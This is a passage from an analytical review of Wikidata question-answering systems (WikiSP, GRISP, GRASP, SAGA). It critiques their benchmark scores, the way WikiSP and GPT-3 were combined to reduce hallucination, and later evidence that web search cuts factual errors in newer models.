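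This is good evidence that F1 on WikiWebQuestions partly measures agreement with the annotators' habits, but weaker evidence that the logs model's answers are right. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and it was choosing the better of two outputs, both of which could be wrong. It may also favor the style of the logs queries, because another language model had cleaned them up.

The explanation also can't account for the whole 24-point drop. GRASP wasn't trained on WikiWebQuestions either, and it scored 75.3 with GPT-4.1. A system can evidently get most of the available points without learning the conventions from the training set, unless the dataset was in GPT-4.1's own training data. Some of the logs model's low score is therefore probably due to real mistakes, for example on the short, vaguely worded questions that people type into a search box. The 8.2 points that GRASP gained from similar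 examples are a more plausible estimate of how much knowing the conventions raises a capable system's score.

Walter and Bast also gave GRISP the gold query with names in place of identifiers, so that it only had to fill in the identifiers. It scored 98.6 F1 on the dev set, against 84.4 when it wrote the query itself. Nearly all the lost points therefore come from deciding what to ask Wikidata for, and annotators can reasonably disagree about that too.

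### Fine-tuning or exploration

On popular questions like those in WikiWebQuestions, a small fine-tuned parser is as accurate as an agent that uses a much larger model. On the questions that both systems answered, GRISP scored 78.8 F1 and GRASP with GPT-4.1 scored 75.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

The fine-tuned parser is much faster and cheaper to run. GRISP takes 4.0 seconds per question on WikiWebQuestions, using one consumer graphics card. On the harder QALD-10 it takes 6.4 seconds, while GRASP takes 22 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 47 with Qwen2.5 72B. Liu and colleagues report that the SPINACH agent, using GPT-4o in 2024, cost an average of 12.5 cents per question on the SPINACH dataset. Simpler questions should need fewer steps and so cost less.

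Agents do much better on unfamiliar questions. The GRASP agent with GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 F1 on QALD-7 and 72.7 on QALD-10, compared with 46.7 and 44.5 for GRISP. Training GRISP on the query logs raised its QALD-7 score to 70.1 but narrowed the gap much less on QALD-10. Where annotated questions exist, giving an agent similar examples is a reasonable compromise, since it brought even GPT-4.1 mini up to GRISP's level on WikiWebQuestions without fine-tuning.

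An agent's score also depends heavily on how researchers run it. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) tested several agents on 1,409 WikiWebQuestions test questions, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for all of them. Their own agent, SAGA, hides properties that don't suit the type of entity it is looking at, such as properties of countries when it looks up a novel. It scored 51.5 F1, compared with 34.4 for the SPINACH agent and 33.7 for GRASP.

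These last two scores are less than half of what GRASP achieved with GPT-4.1 and about half of what SPINACH achieved with GPT-4o. A weaker model is unlikely to be the only reason, because GRASP scored 68.7 with Qwen2.5 72B, which is also open-weight and has fewer parameters. Zhang and Tsuda limited each response to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut some of the reasoning short. They also report that 75.5% of the SPINACH agent's queries returned nothing, which seems inconsistent with its EM of 32.2, since an empty result scores zero. Removing SAGA's type filter lowered its score by only 2.5 points, so the filter explains little of its 17-point lead. For these reasons, the experiment is a poor measure of how good the older agents are. None of the agents in these comparisons used a 2026 frontier model, so the published scores probably understate what exploration can now achieve.

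Two of the newer systems are prone to giving a false answer when Wikidata has none, an error that WikiWebQuestions rarely exposes. The SPINACH agent's instructions say that the answer is guaranteed to be in Wikidata and that the agent should continue until it finds it. GRISP treats an empty result as a mistake and tries other queries until one returns something. Both rules raise scores on a benchmark like WikiWebQuestions, but when Wikidata can't answer a question, they make the system more likely to use a related but wrong query. WikiSP accepts the empty result, and GRASP can decline to answer.

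## Whether answering from Wikidata first reduces hallucination

When WikiSP's query returns nothing, the system built around it passes the question to GPT-3 and labels the reply as a guess. Xu and colleagues present this combination as a way to reduce wrong answers. By their figures, the combination corrects about half of GPT-3's wrong answers to popular questions, but only if users notice every time WikiSP is wrong.

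### The combined system

The user sees a Wikidata result as a full sentence that names the entity and the property, while a guess begins with "GPT-3 guesses that". A user who finds a Wikidata answer unacceptable can give it a thumbs down to see GPT-3's guess as well.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where did Bronx take place?" WikiSP confuses the setting of *A Bronx Tale* with its filming location and replies that "the filming location of 'A Bronx Tale' includes New Jersey and New York". The user notices the words "filming location", rejects the answer and gets GPT-3's guess, the Bronx, which is right.

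WikiSP's reply in this example is true, but it answers a different question. GPT-3's errors can be worse. When asked where the name Melbourne comes from, it gave "melburnum", a Latin word supposedly meaning "blackbird". The city is actually named after Lord Melbourne, a British prime minister. Readers can check WikiSP's answer in the film's Wikidata entry, but GPT-3 gave no source for its Latin word.

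### Results on the dev set

Xu and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. The last column shows the combined system's percentages converted to numbers of questions.

| Answer | GPT-3 alone | Combined system | Questions (of 454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from WikiSP | none | 75.6% | 343 |
| Correct, from GPT-3 | 66.4% | 15.2% | 69 |
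| Incomplete, from GPT-3 | 26.5% | 5.5% | 25 |
| Wrong, from GPT-3 | 7.1% | 3.7% | 17 |

The share of fully correct answers rises by 24 points, from 66.4% to about 91%. About 21 of those points come from fewer incomplete answers and only about three from fewer wrong ones. An incomplete answer isn't a hallucination, as when GPT-3 was asked what Obama has a degree in and correctly named political science but left out law. Xu and colleagues count correct and incomplete answers together as "useful", and the share of useful answers rises only from 92.9% to 96.3%.

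The two columns of percentages don't cover quite the same questions. GPT-3's figures of 66.4%, 26.5% and 7.1% don't match any whole number of questions out of 454, but they do match 291, 116 and 31 out of 438, the size of the preprint's dev set. The preprint reports the same percentages for GPT-3, so Xu and colleagues almost certainly carried them over. This matters little, because if the other 438 questions stayed the same, the 16 extra ones could only put GPT-3's error rate on all 454 between 6.8% and 10.4%.

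The preprint's results allow a cleaner comparison because both systems answered the same 438 questions. The older WikiSP got 304 right. GPT-3 was wrong on 31 questions: 16 of those 304 (5%) and 15 of the other 134 (11%). Questions that are hard for the parser therefore tend to be hard for GPT-3 too, so GPT-3 is wrong more often as a backup than it is overall. In the conference version, it is wrong on 17 of the 111 questions left to it (15%).

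The better parser in the conference version also did not reduce wrong guesses. WikiSP got 39 more questions right than before, and incomplete guesses fell from 37 to 25, but wrong guesses rose from 15 to 17 on the slightly larger set.

### If users accept wrong answers

This way of counting cannot make the combined system look worse than GPT-3. It uses WikiSP's answer where that answer is right and GPT-3's answer everywhere else, so even a poor parser would lower the error rate if it got one question right that GPT-3 got wrong. In real use, nobody marks WikiSP's answers before the user sees them, so a wrong answer from Wikidata stands unless the user rejects it.

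The 3.7% error rate therefore depends on what WikiSP's queries returned for the 111 questions it failed. If every failed query had returned nothing, GPT-3 would have answered all 111 questions and the error rate would be 3.7%. If they had all returned wrong answers and users had accepted them, the error rate would be 24.4%, more than three times GPT-3's own.

Xu and colleagues give only part of the breakdown. Seven of the 111 were reasonable queries that returned nothing, and 13 returned an acceptable answer that differed from the gold one. That leaves 91 questions on which WikiSP may have given a wrong answer. If all 91 answers were wrong and users accepted them, the error rate would be 20.0%, or 21.6% if GPT-3 also guessed wrong on all seven questions whose queries returned nothing.

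WikiSP's F1 on the dev set is only 1.3 points above its exact match, so the 111 failures had an average F1 of about 5 out of 100, and very few of them were nearly right. But an empty result and a completely wrong answer both score zero, so F1 doesn't show how many there were of each.

Each wrong Wikidata answer that a user accepts replaces a GPT-3 guess, which would have been wrong about 15% of the time. On that basis, the combined system is no more accurate than GPT-3 alone once users accept just 18 wrong answers. If WikiSP gave wrong answers to all 91 questions, users would have to catch four out of five to match GPT-3's accuracy.

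Xu and colleagues reply that users can spot a misread question because the answer comes as a full sentence. This works in the Bronx example, where the mistake is visible in the words "filming location", but only if the user reads the whole sentence. Someone who only notices "New Jersey and New York" will believe something false about the story.

Entity-linking mistakes, the most common kind, would be harder to see. If the linker picks the film version of a character instead of the book version and both have the same name, a reader can't tell from the sentence which one it describes. Showing Wikidata's short description next to the name would expose some of these errors.

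Users may also reject correct answers. Asked which European country has the largest population, GPT-3 answered Germany, but the gold answer is Russia. A user who expected Germany might reject "Russia" and then see GPT-3 give the same wrong answer they had in mind. The 75.6% in the table holds only if users never reject a correct answer.

Xu and colleagues report no user study, so we don't know how often people catch WikiSP's mistakes. The low error rate depends on users rejecting wrong answers, but the preprint's authors tell users they "can have full confidence" in answers from the parser. People who follow that advice will reject very few answers.

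### QALD-7 and the missing test result

On the 50 test questions of QALD-7, wrong answers fell from nine (18%) to six (12%). WikiSP got 19 questions right, including three that GPT-3 had got wrong. This is the only combined result on questions from outside WikiWebQuestions, and three questions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit. The assumption about users also matters more here, because WikiSP failed on 31 questions. If it gave wrong answers to all 31 and users accepted them, 62% of the answers would be wrong.

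The paper doesn't report combined results for WikiSP and GPT-3 on the WikiWebQuestions test set, where WikiSP was about ten points less accurate than on dev. WikiSP failed on 494 of the 1,431 test questions. If GPT-3 were wrong on 15% of those, as it was on dev, about 5% of all test questions would end in a wrong guess from GPT-3, even if users rejected every wrong Wikidata answer. If they rejected none, up to 34.5% of test questions could end in a wrong answer. Real use would probably produce more errors, because WikiWebQuestions leaves out questions that Wikidata can't answer.

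### What the title claims

The title *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* suggests that fine-tuning gave a language model more knowledge and made it more truthful, but nobody tested this. The fine-tuned model, LLaMA, only generates queries. Any model-generated facts the user sees come from GPT-3, which Xu and colleagues used without modification. To test the title literally, they would have had to put the questions directly to LLaMA before and after fine-tuning. The extra knowledge comes from Wikidata, and the preprint's title, which refers to "complementing GPT-3", describes the work better.

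The results also depend on Wikidata being correct, which Xu and colleagues explicitly assume. The gold answers come from Wikidata, so WikiSP is marked correct when it repeats a Wikidata error. If GPT-3's answers were compared with the same gold answers, it would be marked wrong for getting such a fact right. These errors are probably rare on popular questions, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often they occur.

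Coverage is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that much digital knowledge, such as that in Wikipedia and news articles, isn't in any database of facts. Bayer took this to suggest that Wikidata may be too limited to answer most users' questions well. Where Wikidata has no answer, the combined system can at best give GPT-3's guess and label it as one. People can use the label to see which answers to check, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

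Xu and colleagues also admit that GPT-3 was already dated. OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine months before the December 2023 conference. The researchers expected their method to be more useful for less popular topics and for events after a model was trained, because the model has less information about them. They didn't test either case, but later work on web search has.

### Lookup and factual errors in newer models

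Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the same models with and without web search. None used Wikidata queries, but they show how much looking things up still helps.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking, without web access, gave correct answers to 55% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each, and wrong answers to 40%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy with web search was 95.1%, so at most 5% of its answers were wrong.

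OpenAI also used another model with web access to check longer answers claim by claim. One of the three tests, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. The other two ask for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and the error rate on those was already below 1.5% without browsing. The results for all three are in OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

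In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025. The models had probably not seen this news in training. Each question included a "not enough information" option.

HalluHard, the hardest of these tests, consists of conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, models must cite a source for each claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

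| Test and measure | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | GPT-5-thinking | 40% | at most 5% |
| FActScore, false claims | GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 2025 news, wrong answers | GPT-5 mini | about 14% | about 3% |
| HalluHard, hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard, hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

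Search reduced errors in every row. These models are no longer the newest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't repeat the comparison. Its section on hallucinations compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors.

Lookup now has few errors left to correct on widely known facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also asked 200 questions about such facts, and five of the smaller commercial models got between 98.5% and 99.5% right without search. Their test was multiple choice, which makes it easier than WikiWebQuestions, because picking the right option is simpler than producing a complete list. Still, a current model would probably make far fewer outright errors on popular questions than GPT-3 did, so WikiSP would have fewer to fix. Lookup now helps mainly with recent and obscure facts,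 as Xu and colleagues predicted.

Two other findings support WikiSP's design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, so search can make up for smaller size. A model that decides when to search may also search too rarely. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, though it got 38 of those 39 right. WikiSP avoids this problem by querying Wikidata for every question.

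The HalluHard results are the most relevant to the case for checkable answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking with search cited a missing or incorrect source for only 6.4% of its claims, but 51.6% of its claims went beyond what the source supported. For Claude Opus 4.5, 29.5% of claims went beyond the source. Some of these claims may be true, but a reader has to open the source to find out that it doesn't support them.

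A Wikidata query avoids this failure because it returns only what is in the database, and the user can find the fact in the entity's entry. The remaining risks are that the fact is wrong in Wikidata or that it answers a different question, as in the Bronx example. The user can check for the second by reading one sentence carefully, which is much less work than checking a claim against a research paper.

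There is still good reason to give users answers they can check, but querying Wikidata first is useful in fewer cases than it was in 2023. Web search covers far more questions and already removes most errors on short factual ones. A Wikidata query is most useful when the fact is in the database and the user wants to see exactly where it came from. No published study has both compared the two methods on the same questions and recorded how many wrong answers users accept.
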